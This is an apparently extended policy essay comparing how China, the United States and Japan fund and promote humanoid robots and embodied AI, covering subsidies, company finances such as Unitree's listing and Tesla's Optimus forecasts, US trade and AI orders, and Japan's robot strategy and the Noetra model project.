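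Local governments give more direct help. Minhang, a district of Shanghai, pays up to 30% of the cost of developing a core robot part, up to 30 million yuan. A company that spent 100 million yuan on a new joint could get the full 30 million if it owned the intellectual property and had begun to sell the product. Minhang also pays up to 30% of the cost of computing for major innovations, up to 5 million yuan a year.

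Other local governments subsidise the buyers of humanoids. A start-up might develop a robot's joints with a grant, train the robot at a public training centre, and sell it to a customer whose purchase the city subsidises. Each subsidy is modest, but together they reduce the start-up's risk at nearly every stage.

They also encourage duplication. Tianjin's robot plan, *天津市智能机器人产业创新发展行动方案（2026—2028年）*, includes the 20 training workplaces that the June campaign requires. It adds 100 demonstration uses of its own by 2028, as many as the campaign's target for the whole country in 2026. The city also wants at least 60% of its robot industry's supplies to come from the area around Beijing and Tianjin. That may suit Tianjin, but if every region seeks its own supply chain, China will end up with more joint and motor factories than it needs.

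### Unitree, from robot dogs to the stock market

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016 as a maker of civilian robots. According to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), the company sold 33,294 quadrupeds and 5,632 humanoids between 2023 and 2025. It shipped more than 5,500 of the humanoids in 2025, so until then it had sold almost only quadrupeds. Its revenue grew more than tenfold, from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 1.7 billion in 2025, when it made a profit.

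Unitree's low prices suit its customers. Caixin reports that buyers use its robots mainly for commercial shows and scientific research, and that the robots have not yet reached production sites on a large scale. Research laboratories want a sturdy robot that their own staff can program, and show organizers want one that can dance. Neither needs a robot that can assemble cables, so Unitree had good commercial reasons to perfect backflips before factory skills, whatever officials hoped robots would do in factories.

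Foreign customers supplied 44% of Unitree's main revenue in 2025. It therefore has a strong interest in keeping markets open and preserving its image as a civilian company, since foreign restrictions could deprive it of much of its business.

The state helped Unitree raise money by letting it list quickly. The company applied to Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, on 20 March 2026, and the listing committee approved the application in a record 73 days. Analysts cited in Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026) saw the speed as a sign that regulators considered embodied AI important. Two other robot makers, Leju and Deep Robotics, had also applied by then.

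Unitree sold a tenth of its shares for about 6.1 billion yuan. Its backers include Meituan and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies (DIGITIMES, *Unitree's impending IPO draws Meituan and Tencent as investors*, 2026). The state doesn't need to own Unitree to influence it, and the founder, Wang, still controls the company because he and related parties kept 65% of the votes with 31% of the shares.

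Unitree's shares rose from 150.80 yuan to as much as 1,100 when trading began on 19 August, according to China Daily's *Robotics boom fueling nation's tech ambitions* (2026). They closed at 845 yuan, valuing the company at 342 billion yuan, or about 200 times its 2025 revenue. A State Council research centre expects the whole Chinese embodied AI market to be worth 400 billion yuan in 2030.

In Unitree's first results after the listing, for the third quarter of 2026, revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier but net profit was 17% lower. Research spending rose 250%. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) reports a share price of 666 yuan the next day, still more than four times the offer price.

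The extra research money went mainly into AI models, computing, staff and new products. Z Finance calculates that Unitree spent about 19% of what it earned in the quarter on research. Reuters' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026) describes the same shift across the industry. Chinese companies can already build agile robots at a good price, and they now have to pay for the AI that would make them useful in factories.

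### AgiBot and UBTech

AgiBot and UBTech depend more on factories than Unitree does. In 2026 Shanghai-based AgiBot broadcast one of its robots working an eight-hour shift on a real production line at a tablet computer factory in Nanchang. An AgiBot executive told Economic Information Daily that the company would have 100 G2 robots at work in the third quarter and then move into car, chip and energy plants. In China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AgiBot's executives call 2026 the first year of deployment for embodied AI.

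A hundred robots is a small number for a year of large-scale deployment. Still, an eight-hour live broadcast is better evidence than an edited video, because viewers can see the stoppages.

UBTech has placed its Walker humanoids with several large manufacturers, including electric carmakers. The robots inspect parts, sort materials and do simple assembly while UBTech tests whether they remain reliable and can work together. Placing robots in factories may be slower than selling them to universities and stage shows, because a factory manager can compare the robot with the worker beside it, who is still more efficient. But if the robots improve, UBTech will already know the factories and have records of the work.

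The June campaign helps these two companies most directly, because it gives them more workplaces to learn in. Unitree can benefit too, since the campaign also covers quadrupeds.

### Why Chinese laboratories release their models

China's AI laboratories also supply part of what robots need. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have published many open-weight models, which robot makers can train further on their own recordings. Robot makers pay no fee for each use, and no foreign supplier can cut off their access.

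The laboratories have their own reasons for releasing models for free. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and developers who build on its free models may rent its computers to run them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication Waves in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary lead, and that openness helps attract talent. A laboratory that is somewhat behind the American leaders also loses less revenue by releasing its models, because it would struggle to charge the highest prices anyway. Foreign companies that wouldn't send their data to a Chinese server may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines.

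The government encourages all this. The State Council wants universities to give students course credit and academic staff recognition for open-source work. It presents AI as an international public good and promises to help poorer countries build their own capabilities. The AI + Manufacturing policy aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, and in the June notice the government asks consortia to share their robot models.

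But DeepSeek was releasing open-weight models well before the AI Plus policy appeared in August 2025, so the state seems to have adopted a practice that already suited the companies. This makes a limit on open-weight models harder to accept, because Beijing would have to restrain its companies' main way of winning users abroad and withdraw something it has offered to poorer countries.

### A bubble, or the next electric car?

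On 27 November 2025 Li Chao, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said that China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025) reports that Li warned of a glut of similar products that could leave less room for research. The commission promised industry standards and rules for companies entering and leaving the market.

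According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, Li said the industry was growing by more than 50% a year and that every frontier industry has to balance "speed" and "bubble". Bloomberg compared the boom to earlier Chinese investment booms in shared bicycles and computer chips, many of which ended with small companies failing. UBTech's shares rose by more than 4% the day after the warning, apparently because investors expected the strongest companies to gain from a shake-out.

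The figures support the worry about duplication. Economic Information Daily reports that Chinese companies had launched over 330 humanoid models by 2025 and shipped about 17,000 robots that year, an average of roughly 50 per model. Few companies can recover the cost of designing a robot from 50 sales. MERICS describes a price war in which many makers are losing money, and links it to involution, the Chinese term for a cycle of overproduction and self-defeating competition. Unitree is an exception. Its gross margin fell during 2026, but it still kept about half of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its products.

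A more serious criticism is that public buying inflates demand. Many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to training centres and research laboratories. When a public training centre buys robots to collect data for robot makers, the sale counts as demand even though no customer has yet found the robot worth its price. The June campaign could add to this, because a state company with a quota of ten workplaces may host robots to satisfy its supervisors. Supporters also expect the campaign to generate orders, but they consider this useful. Wei Kai, of a research academy under the industry ministry, told Economic Information Daily that it would quickly bring in orders and speed up the switch to Chinese motors, gears and sensors.

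Their best argument is the precedent of electric cars. MERICS recounts how one leading Western company, Tesla, faced many state-backed Chinese rivals. These rivals first learned to make cheap cars, then became technically competent, and are now ready to compete worldwide. Wang Xingxing has said robotics is where electric vehicles were ten years earlier. On this view, the state can accept the failure of most of its 150 companies, as long as the survivors are strong and the suppliers and engineers remain.

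The comparison with electric cars is fair for manufacturing, and the fact that many of China's humanoid makers will fail is not a good reason to dismiss their robots. But early electric cars, though expensive and limited in range, could already do a car's job, and larger production helped lower their cost. Most humanoids can't yet do a factory worker's job at any price. Making more of them will help only if the robots at work produce data that improves the models, or if better models arrive from elsewhere, as they have several times in 2026. The number of robots in place at the end of the June campaign will be a poor measure of whether this is happening. A better measure would be how many of the host companies order more robots with their own money.

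## What drives Silicon Valley's firms, and what does Washington want from them?

American robot makers have no state campaign to place their robots in workplaces, so they need paying customers or patient investors. So far they have mostly found investors. *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind*, a report by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, puts 2025 sales at about 150 humanoids each for three leading American makers, Tesla, Figure and Agility. China's Unitree alone sold 5,500. The gap has since widened. Estimates cited in Zhang's *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist* (2026) imply that all makers outside China together shipped fewer than 600 in the first half of 2026.

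Investors still value some of these companies at tens of billions of dollars, and American laboratories keep spending heavily on the models that could run the robots.

### Why the frontier laboratories can't slow down

A frontier model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one, because many business customers can switch with a small change to their software. Yet the laboratories have to order computing power years ahead. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. OpenAI then expected to end the year with annualised revenue of a little over $20 billion. It later gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion for computing by 2030. Either sum makes sense only if revenue grows many times over, which is unlikely for a company whose models have fallen behind.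 A laboratory that paused for six months would still owe money for its data centres.

Anthropic has a further reason for keeping up. Its founders, who came from OpenAI, argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. They may well be sincere, but their argument gives the company much the same incentive as its rivals, since a careful laboratory that falls behind loses influence. Google DeepMind is under less financial pressure because its parent company, Alphabet, can pay for research out of advertising profits. But much of that advertising appears beside search results, and people now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to search for.

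For all three laboratories, robots are an extra market for models they would build anyway. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, largely because it lacked training data, and later resumed work on robotics. By November 2026 its general model GPT-6.2 Astra had come first in Artificial Analysis's test with a simulated humanoid. A laboratory that gets some of its robot skills as a by-product can afford to sell them cheaply, which makes it harder for companies that sell nothing else to compete.

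### Robot makers and the promise of volume

Investors valued Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, at $39 billion in September 2025. If it sold 150 robots that year, its valuation was $260 million per robot sold, so investors were paying for robots that Figure might sell later. Its founder, Brett Adcock, said in early 2025 that he saw a path to shipping 100,000 robots over four years.

Figure reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during an eleven-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Such trials produce useful recordings and evidence of reliability, but little revenue.

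Large targets also have a practical purpose. A gear manufacturer won't build a new factory for an order of 150 robots, and without the factory the gears stay expensive. If a robot maker can persuade its suppliers that it will need parts for a million robots, it may get the low prices that would let it sell a million. ITIF argues that costs fall and quality improves as production grows, so companies that sell many robots early become hard to catch. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a target is a production plan or a sales pitch.

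### Optimus: promises and deliveries

Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is the best case for checking such promises, because Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, has made so many. In September 2025 he wrote that about 80% of Tesla's value would come from Optimus. Two months later shareholders approved a pay plan for him whose milestones include delivering a million robots.

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | Outcome by December 2026 |
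|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026 | Early production only, and no deliveries to other companies |
| March 2025 | About 5,000 robots in 2025 | About 150 sold, by ITIF's count |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

ITIF counts the 150 Optimus robots as sales, but Tesla hadn't begun delivering to outside customers, so they were presumably for its own use. In January 2026 Musk conceded that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

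Tesla made real progress on its Optimus robot in October 2026. It has started early production in Fremont, California, where it used to build two of its car models (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). It has installed most of a line there designed for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk expects reaching that rate to take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla is also preparing a line in Texas with a planned capacity of ten million a year (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*).

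These are capacities, so they give little indication of how many robots Tesla is making. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that the company disclosed no output, orders or revenue for Optimus. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier limits the speed of the whole line.

Musk told investors that Tesla still had to solve the robot's AI, electromechanical design and durability, so that it doesn't wear out after a month. The hand is the hardest part of the hardware. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to withstand constant rubbing, and they can't heal as skin does. The custom gears aren't reliable enough yet either.

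Tesla also needs more data to train its robots. Its customers collect driving data for it every day, but no comparable fleet of robots exists. So the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. If the parts for each robot cost $46,000, Morgan Stanley's estimate for an earlier Optimus, the parts alone would cost between $460 million and $920 million.

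Tesla earned an operating profit of $718 million in the third quarter of 2026, 56% less than a year earlier, while its revenue stayed flat at $28.05 billion. In *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, Lambert (2026) links the fall to higher spending on AI and its Optimus robot. Research spending rose 69% to $2.76 billion. The increase of about $1.1 billion was larger than the fall in operating profit, although some of it went into AI for cars. Car sales are in effect funding the robot, and Tesla can continue this only while its car business stays profitable or investors stay patient.

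In early December Musk still expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. If he is right, outside deliveries will come a year or more later than he forecast in 2024, a tolerable delay for a new kind of machine. His volume forecast was probably much further off. He expected about 5,000 robots in 2025, and ITIF counts only about 150 sold, though Tesla may have built more. This is a reason for anyone planning around American humanoids to discount the promised volumes more than the promised dates.

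### Selling the intelligence without the machine

Physical Intelligence, in San Francisco, and Skild AI, in Pittsburgh, develop models that other companies' robots can run. Physical Intelligence raised $600 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $5.6 billion. Skild raised about $1.4 billion in January 2026 at a valuation of more than $14 billion, over 450 times its reported 2025 revenue of roughly $30 million, so its investors are also paying for growth they expect.

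Such a company doesn't have to solve Tesla's problem with fingers. It wants its model to work with as many hands, arms and legs as possible, because every new type of robot brings more customers and more varied data. It therefore benefits commercially from cheap robots, wherever they are made.

However, robot makers may not want to buy the most valuable part of their product from another company. Figure ended its collaboration with OpenAI in February 2025 and switched to its own models, and Tesla develops its own too. Specialists also face competition from the frontier laboratories, whose general models are getting better at controlling robots. A specialist's models have to stay clearly better than both the robot makers' and the laboratories' models, or much cheaper.

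Physical Intelligence has also released open-weight models, starting with its first, π0, in early 2025. This gets researchers to try the models on robots the company doesn't own. DeepSeek and Alibaba have similar reasons for openness, and companies in both San Francisco and Hangzhou would object to a limit on open-weight models on commercial grounds.

### What Washington asks of the AI companies

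Washington wants American companies to stay ahead of China in AI, and it mostly tries to help them by clearing obstacles. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous" regulations, building data centres faster and exporting more American AI to allies. It also supported open-weight models. Robots were a small part of the plan. Under it, the Commerce Department was to bring companies and officials together to find weak points in the supply chains for American robots and drones.

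In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration argued that differing state rules made compliance inconsistent and costly, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

By June 2026 the government wanted to see the most capable models before the public did. *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026) describes a process for reviewing the national security risks of advanced AI systems before their release. Although participation is voluntary, the process makes the government a potential customer for safety testing, and officials who have examined a model will find it easier to write rules later.

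On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the government's term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. The White House announced an accord with the industry the same day. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

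Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI as a security matter as well as an industry to promote.

### Robot imports: a security threat without a tariff

On 2 September 2025, the Commerce Department opened an investigation of imported robots, industrial machinery and their parts. It acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The machinery included presses, industrial furnaces and computer-controlled machine tools.

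Trump signed the resulting proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), on 28 October 2026. In it he accepts that these imports threaten national security but sets no tariffs. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) gives the reasons: the United States needs the machines to build aircraft, ships and munitions, American companies don't make enough of them, and some foreign parts carry cybersecurity risks. Trump told the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the US trade representative to negotiate with trading partners of their choice and report within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, the president may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production.

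A tariff would hurt some of the companies it was meant to help. Tesla's parts cost $46,000 per robot, so a 25% tariff would add $11,500 to the cost of each robot if all the parts were imported. Factories, which installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, 12% more than the year before, would pay more for their equipment too. The Chinese news site Phoenix also notes that the delay pushed any tariff past the November midterm elections, in which the cost of living was voters' main concern.

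Robot makers welcomed the proclamation anyway. According to the Taiwanese site Yam News, Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics took it as a strong sign that the government would support a domestic supply chain. Robert Little, formerly a robotics strategist at the components company Novanta, worried most about sensors, actuators and precision gears, where American supply is limited. His concern is reasonable, because Japan's FANUC and Yaskawa can assemble more robots in the United States, as they have said they will, and still import the parts that are hardest to make.

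### Bills, a coalition and an order that didn't come

Members of Congress have tried to restrict Chinese robots and to plan for American ones. In early 2026 members of both parties proposed the American Security Robotics Act. Robohub reports that the bill would stop federal agencies from buying or operating humanoid robots and unmanned ground vehicles made by foreign adversaries. It mainly targets China. In 2025 a Republican proposal, reported by Particle News and others, would have created a national robotics commission through the annual defence bill, but the final bill left it out.

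The companies have lobbied for more government involvement. At a House hearing on robotics in April 2026, Robbins (2026), representing an association of uncrewed-vehicle makers, said embodied AI was about to have a "transformational impact". In May a coalition of robotics companies called Robots for America published a joint policy platform. According to BriefGlance's *US Taps Robotics Industry to Forge New Industrial Future* (2026), the White House and federal agencies had asked for the group. If so, officials were encouraging the industry to lobby them, perhaps because they wanted public support for something they already planned to do.

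In December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, Politico reported that the administration was considering an executive order on robotics for 2026, and that Lutnick had been meeting robotics executives and was "all in" on speeding up the industry. Robotics 24/7's *Trump administration eyes national robotics strategy in effort to compete with China* took the report as a sign that years of requests for a strategy were having an effect. By early December 2026, there was still no sign that Trump had signed one. He had issued orders on AI in general and a proclamation on robot imports, but none of these set goals for what American robots should do or who should buy them.

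### Does the United States need a robot strategy?

Jeff Burnstein heads the Association for Advancing Automation, the main trade association for American automation companies. He said in Beijing in August 2026 that the United States had never had a national robotics strategy, whereas China had followed one for more than a decade. Zhang reported this for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in printing it, but Burnstein had been lobbying for a strategy at home long before, and his members would benefit from one. He still thought the race was "wide open", with China ahead in hardware and the United States in AI and software, and he thought the two countries could work together on safety standards.

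Cheung's *The Deployment Gap* makes the most detailed case for a strategy. He argues that American start-ups get stuck between a good prototype and regular sales because factories won't reorganise around an immature machine, and the machine can't mature without working in factories. China's June campaign breaks this circle by supplying the customers. Cheung wants federal agencies to do the same on a smaller scale by buying robots for dangerous work such as nuclear maintenance and fighting wildfires. Payment would depend on measured results, and government sites would serve as shared testing grounds.

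This has an American precedent. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to guarantee the rare-earth company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years and to buy its magnets over the long term, so that the company could invest without fearing that prices would collapse.

Other proposals differ mainly in who would be in charge. Cheung co-wrote a call in The Wire China for a White House body to coordinate scattered federal programmes. The *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, also proposes that the White House lead. It warns that the country could come to depend on China for robots, as it already does for small drones.

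The weakness these proposals share is their assumption that the country with the most robots at work will pull ahead because it will have the most data. If general AI models keep producing large gains, as they did in 2026, a country could skip much of the expensive early deployment and buy robots once they work. Strategic Computing, an earlier large technology programme that the American government started in response to a rival, also missed its main goal, although its narrower projects produced useful results.

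That history supports the modest parts of Cheung's plan. A federal agency that buys a robot to inspect a contaminated building gets something useful even if the theory about data turns out to be wrong. Cheung wants agencies to buy solutions to particular problems, whether or not the robot has legs. Having no plan also has drawbacks. Hardly anyone in the United States is responsible for ensuring the country can build a precision gear, and the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society describes the Pentagon as one of the main funders of American robot hardware. Without a civilian strategy, the armed forces will have a larger say in which robots the country develops.

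### Do the companies use China to avoid regulation?

Critics accuse Silicon Valley of answering every proposed rule with a warning that China will win, and there is good evidence for this. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, citing competition with China as a reason. It used the same argument about copyright, warning that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones couldn't. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, and complained that fifty American states might each set their own AI rules.

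The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political campaign group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The group opposes candidates who favour strict state regulation of AI, and said at its launch that bad policy could give China the lead in AI.

Altman's position has changed. In May 2023 he told the Senate that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Two years later, at a Senate hearing about winning the AI race, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Between the two hearings the models had become more capable, which would normally be a reason for more oversight, but the administration had also changed, and DeepSeek had shown that Chinese laboratories were closer behind American ones than many Americans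 thought.

The accusation doesn't fit every company. Anthropic invokes China as often as anyone, but to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. It opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in September 2025 it endorsed a California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The robot makers talk about China to get subsidies, federal orders and protection from Unitree. Huang has argued that Nvidia should be allowed to sell more chips to China so that Chinese developers keep relying on American technology. The threat from China is real, but each company tends to cite it in support of the policy that suits its business.

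The companies reply that they want one federal standard instead of fifty state ones, not an absence of rules. They have a fair point that small companies can't afford a legal team for every state. They also argue that Chinese laboratories are only months behind, so the United States could lose its lead after even a short delay.

To use that against a particular rule, though, they would have to show how much time the rule takes. Publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a frontier model, but a long wait for approval could matter a lot. Chinese companies are regulated too. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before release, and its laboratories have caught up considerably under those rules. Congress was not persuaded that the race justified a ban on state laws, and in July 2025 the Senate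 voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

The China argument also applies only to limits that bind American companies but not Chinese ones. It is much weaker if Chinese companies accept the same limits and somebody can check that they comply. A company that sincerely makes this argument should therefore be willing to support a limit on both sides, even if it opposes a similar law in California.

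## What does Japan want, and how does it plan to get it?

Japan has about 74 million people aged 15 to 64, down from 87 million in the mid-1990s, and its official population institute expects about 62 million in 2040. By late 2024 the total population had fallen for fourteen years in a row, and the working-age share was down to 59.6%. According to AllMind AI's *Japan's 2040 Physical AI Market Goal*, companies used to buy robots for efficiency, but as the workforce shrinks, many now buy them because they worry about staying open.

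So far, Japan has coped with its shrinking working-age population mostly by employing more women and older people. But nearly a third of the population is already 65 or over, so Japan can't do this indefinitely. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, government roadmaps treat robots as crucial to preventing a collapse in output, especially in health care, elderly care and manual work. Japan also aims to take in 1.23 million foreign workers under its labour migration programmes, about a tenth of the fall in the working-age population expected by 2040.

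Japan's labour shortage makes robots easier to accept there than in China, where many young people can't find work. A robot that carries laundry in a Japanese nursing home is probably doing a job the home couldn't fill. The home also doesn't need the world's most advanced robot, as long as the one it buys works. If the labour shortage were Japan's only concern, it could accept limits on the most powerful AI models fairly easily.

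### A strong position in the smaller market

The government also wants to save Japan's robot industry. In 2022, Japanese companies had 65.9% of world sales of industrial robots, a market worth 0.8 trillion yen. They had only 11.7% of sales of service robots, which work outside manufacturing, and that market was worth 2.8 trillion yen. These figures come from *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026), a paper by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) for the committee that prepared its robot strategy.

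Japanese companies earned about 530 billion yen from industrial robots and 330 billion from service robots. Chinese companies earned about 930 billion yen from service robots alone, more than Japanese companies earned from both kinds combined. The comparison somewhat overstates China's strength in robotics, because METI counts drones as service robots.

McKinsey's *Japan’s $100 billion opportunity in general-purpose robotics* forecasts that demand for industrial robots will grow by only about 3% a year until 2040, to roughly $80 billion, while the market for general-purpose robots will grow from less than $1 billion in 2025 to about $370 billion. Japan's share of industrial robot production is already falling. No Japanese company is among the ten largest suppliers of humanoids, although a team at Waseda University in Tokyo built the first full-scale one in the early 1970s.

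METI uses a very similar forecast of 60 trillion yen for general-purpose robots in 2040, but it took that figure from McKinsey, so the two forecasts aren't independent. Japan's targets for 2040 therefore rest largely on one consultancy's estimate of a market that hardly exists yet.

### From a promotion law to a spending plan

The AI Promotion Act, which Japan's parliament passed in May 2025, put the prime minister in charge of a new AI headquarters and required the government to write a basic plan for AI. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the law has no fines. Officials can investigate serious harm and give guidance. If Japan agreed with other countries to limit what its AI companies build, it would need a stronger law or companies willing to comply.

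The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, which includes physical AI (the Japanese term for embodied AI), in December 2025. By June 2026 officials were working on a new draft, in which the Cabinet Office (2026) describes the use of AI agents as "directly linked to national strength", including defence.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government then made AI robots part of a much larger growth strategy. The Japan Growth Strategy of 21 July 2026 covers 17 fields and 62 products and technologies, each with a plan for public and private investment. According to SEISANZAI Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026), a March draft lists AI and semiconductors first among the fields and names AI robots as a key product. The government wants over 30% of the world AI robot market by 2040, or about 20 trillion yen of an expected 60 trillion.

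Several large sums appear in reports about these plans, and the smaller ones seem to be parts of the larger ones:

| Sum | Period | Purpose | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 387.3 billion yen | First year | A Japanese AI model for robots | Government |
| Up to 1 trillion yen | Five years | The same model | Government |
| 10.5 trillion yen | Until 2040 | Physical AI | Government and companies |
| 370 trillion yen | Until 2040 | All 17 fields | Government and companies |

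The last figure comes from AFP's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots*, and the 10.5 trillion yen comes from Digital Today's *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040*. Both are investment targets that depend on companies spending their own money. Physical AI would get less than 3% of the total, or about 750 billion yen a year.

### Ten million robots, but not ten million humanoids

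On 30 June 2026 METI released a revised AI robotics strategy. The minister, Ryosei Akazawa, repeated its goal of introducing about 10 million robots by 2040, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Japan plans to deploy 10 million robots by 2040* described these as humanoid robots, but the minister didn't use the word "humanoid", and the official summary of the strategy refers only to "AI robots" (AIロボット).

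The target of 10 million covers any AI robot at work in 18 fields, from shipbuilding and farming to hotels and policing. A wheeled machine that cleans a station at night could presumably count. The revision added health care as one field, and food service and food manufacturing as another. Mistaking the target for one about humanoids is understandable, because METI's market forecast covers general-purpose robots, mainly humanoids.

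Ten million robots would be a large number even if none had legs. To reach it by 2040, Japan would have to add an average of about 700,000 a year from 2027, about 18 times the number of industrial robots that American factories installed in 2025. It would then have one AI robot for every six people of working age. The target is easier to reach if simple, cheap machines count, so the number of robots alone will be a poor measure of how much work they do.

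The government is still pursuing humanoids. In December 2025 it made general-purpose humanoids a priority in its Moonshot programme, which pays for high-risk research over decades. One of the programme's goals is for 90% of people to feel comfortable with robots by 2030.

### Starting with patrols and pallets

METI used to pay for development and demonstrations first and encourage companies to buy robots later. It now wants to support makers and buyers at the same time. Robots at work would produce data that developers would use to improve the models, and better robots would find more buyers. China's June campaign follows similar reasoning, but Japan relies more on subsidies than on workplace quotas, and its schedule is slower. Dawn's *Japan to set up global hubs for AI robotics research* (2026) reports that the government aims for practical use in each field by 2030.

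The strategy starts with eight groups of tasks that involve little more than patrolling or moving things:

- inspection outdoors
- inspection indoors
- transport outdoors
- transport indoors
- cleaning
- loading and stacking goods
- handling objects
- welding, painting and processing

Japan plans to start on work that needs fingers from around 2030, because officials consider it too difficult and expensive for now. This seems sensible, since robots with multi-fingered hands still fail at many simple jobs, and a hospital can use a robot that moves trolleys before robots can fold sheets.

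The government also wants to be an early customer. In the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, it promises steady public orders in disaster response, construction, defence and research, along with support for factories that make general-purpose robots, motors, gears and sensors. It also plans a national centre with replicas of difficult workplaces, such as a nuclear plant being dismantled, where companies can test robots and collect data. Cheung wants American agencies to do much the same, so Japan's experience may show whether his idea works.

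As with China's campaign, repeat orders without a subsidy would be a better measure of success than the number of robots in place.

### Noetra and the Japanese model

The most expensive part of the plan so far is a Japanese AI model for robots. Its developer, Noetra, is a Tokyo company led by Hironobu Tamba, who previously built language models at SoftBank. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda each took more than 10% of the company, according to The Nation's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*. The company's 44 investors also include the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, and banks, steelmakers and a drug company.

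On 30 June 2026 the government chose Noetra and a national research institute, AIST, to lead the project. Noetra will develop the main model, and AIST will do more exploratory research with institutions in the United States, Canada, France and Britain. *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, from the project's funding agency, NEDO, argues for a domestic model because Japanese companies now build their specialised AI on foreign models, which costs the country money and leaves supply uncertain, and because manufacturers want to protect their factory data. Tamba told Asia Times that if a foreign law or a crisis cut off an AI controlling production, "the factory’s lines could be shut down".

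Noetra plans to develop the model in stages, starting in the fiscal year to March 2027 with a reasoning model that understands Japanese and follows instructions. By fiscal 2028 it plans a model that can also handle images, video and audio. By fiscal 2030 it hopes to have one that understands space and the physical properties of objects, the ability a robot would need most.

Noetra expects to begin building its own computing centre in April 2027 and to open it in June 2028, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Until then it will rent computing from Japanese providers. If the centre opens on time, the company will have only about nine months to use it before its deadline for the second stage.

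Noetra had not released a model by early December 2026. Only its first two years of public funding are fixed. After that, the government will review the project every year, according to theCUBE Research, an American analyst firm. These reviews could stop a failing project, but officials may find it hard to stop funding a company in which much of Japanese industry has invested.

The project resembles the Fifth Generation computer project, for which rival companies also lent engineers to a new organisation. Noetra is buying the same kind of processors as everyone else instead of using specialised machines, as that project did. But a five-year plan can still fall behind when foreign models improve every few months. GPT-6.2 Astra can already control a simulated humanoid fairly well, and Noetra's comparable model is more than three years away.

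Money is another problem, because one trillion yen is only about $6 billion, or 1% of what OpenAI has told investors it expects to spend on computing by 2030. Tamba sees Noetra as a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*), but this budget is unlikely to produce the world's best model.

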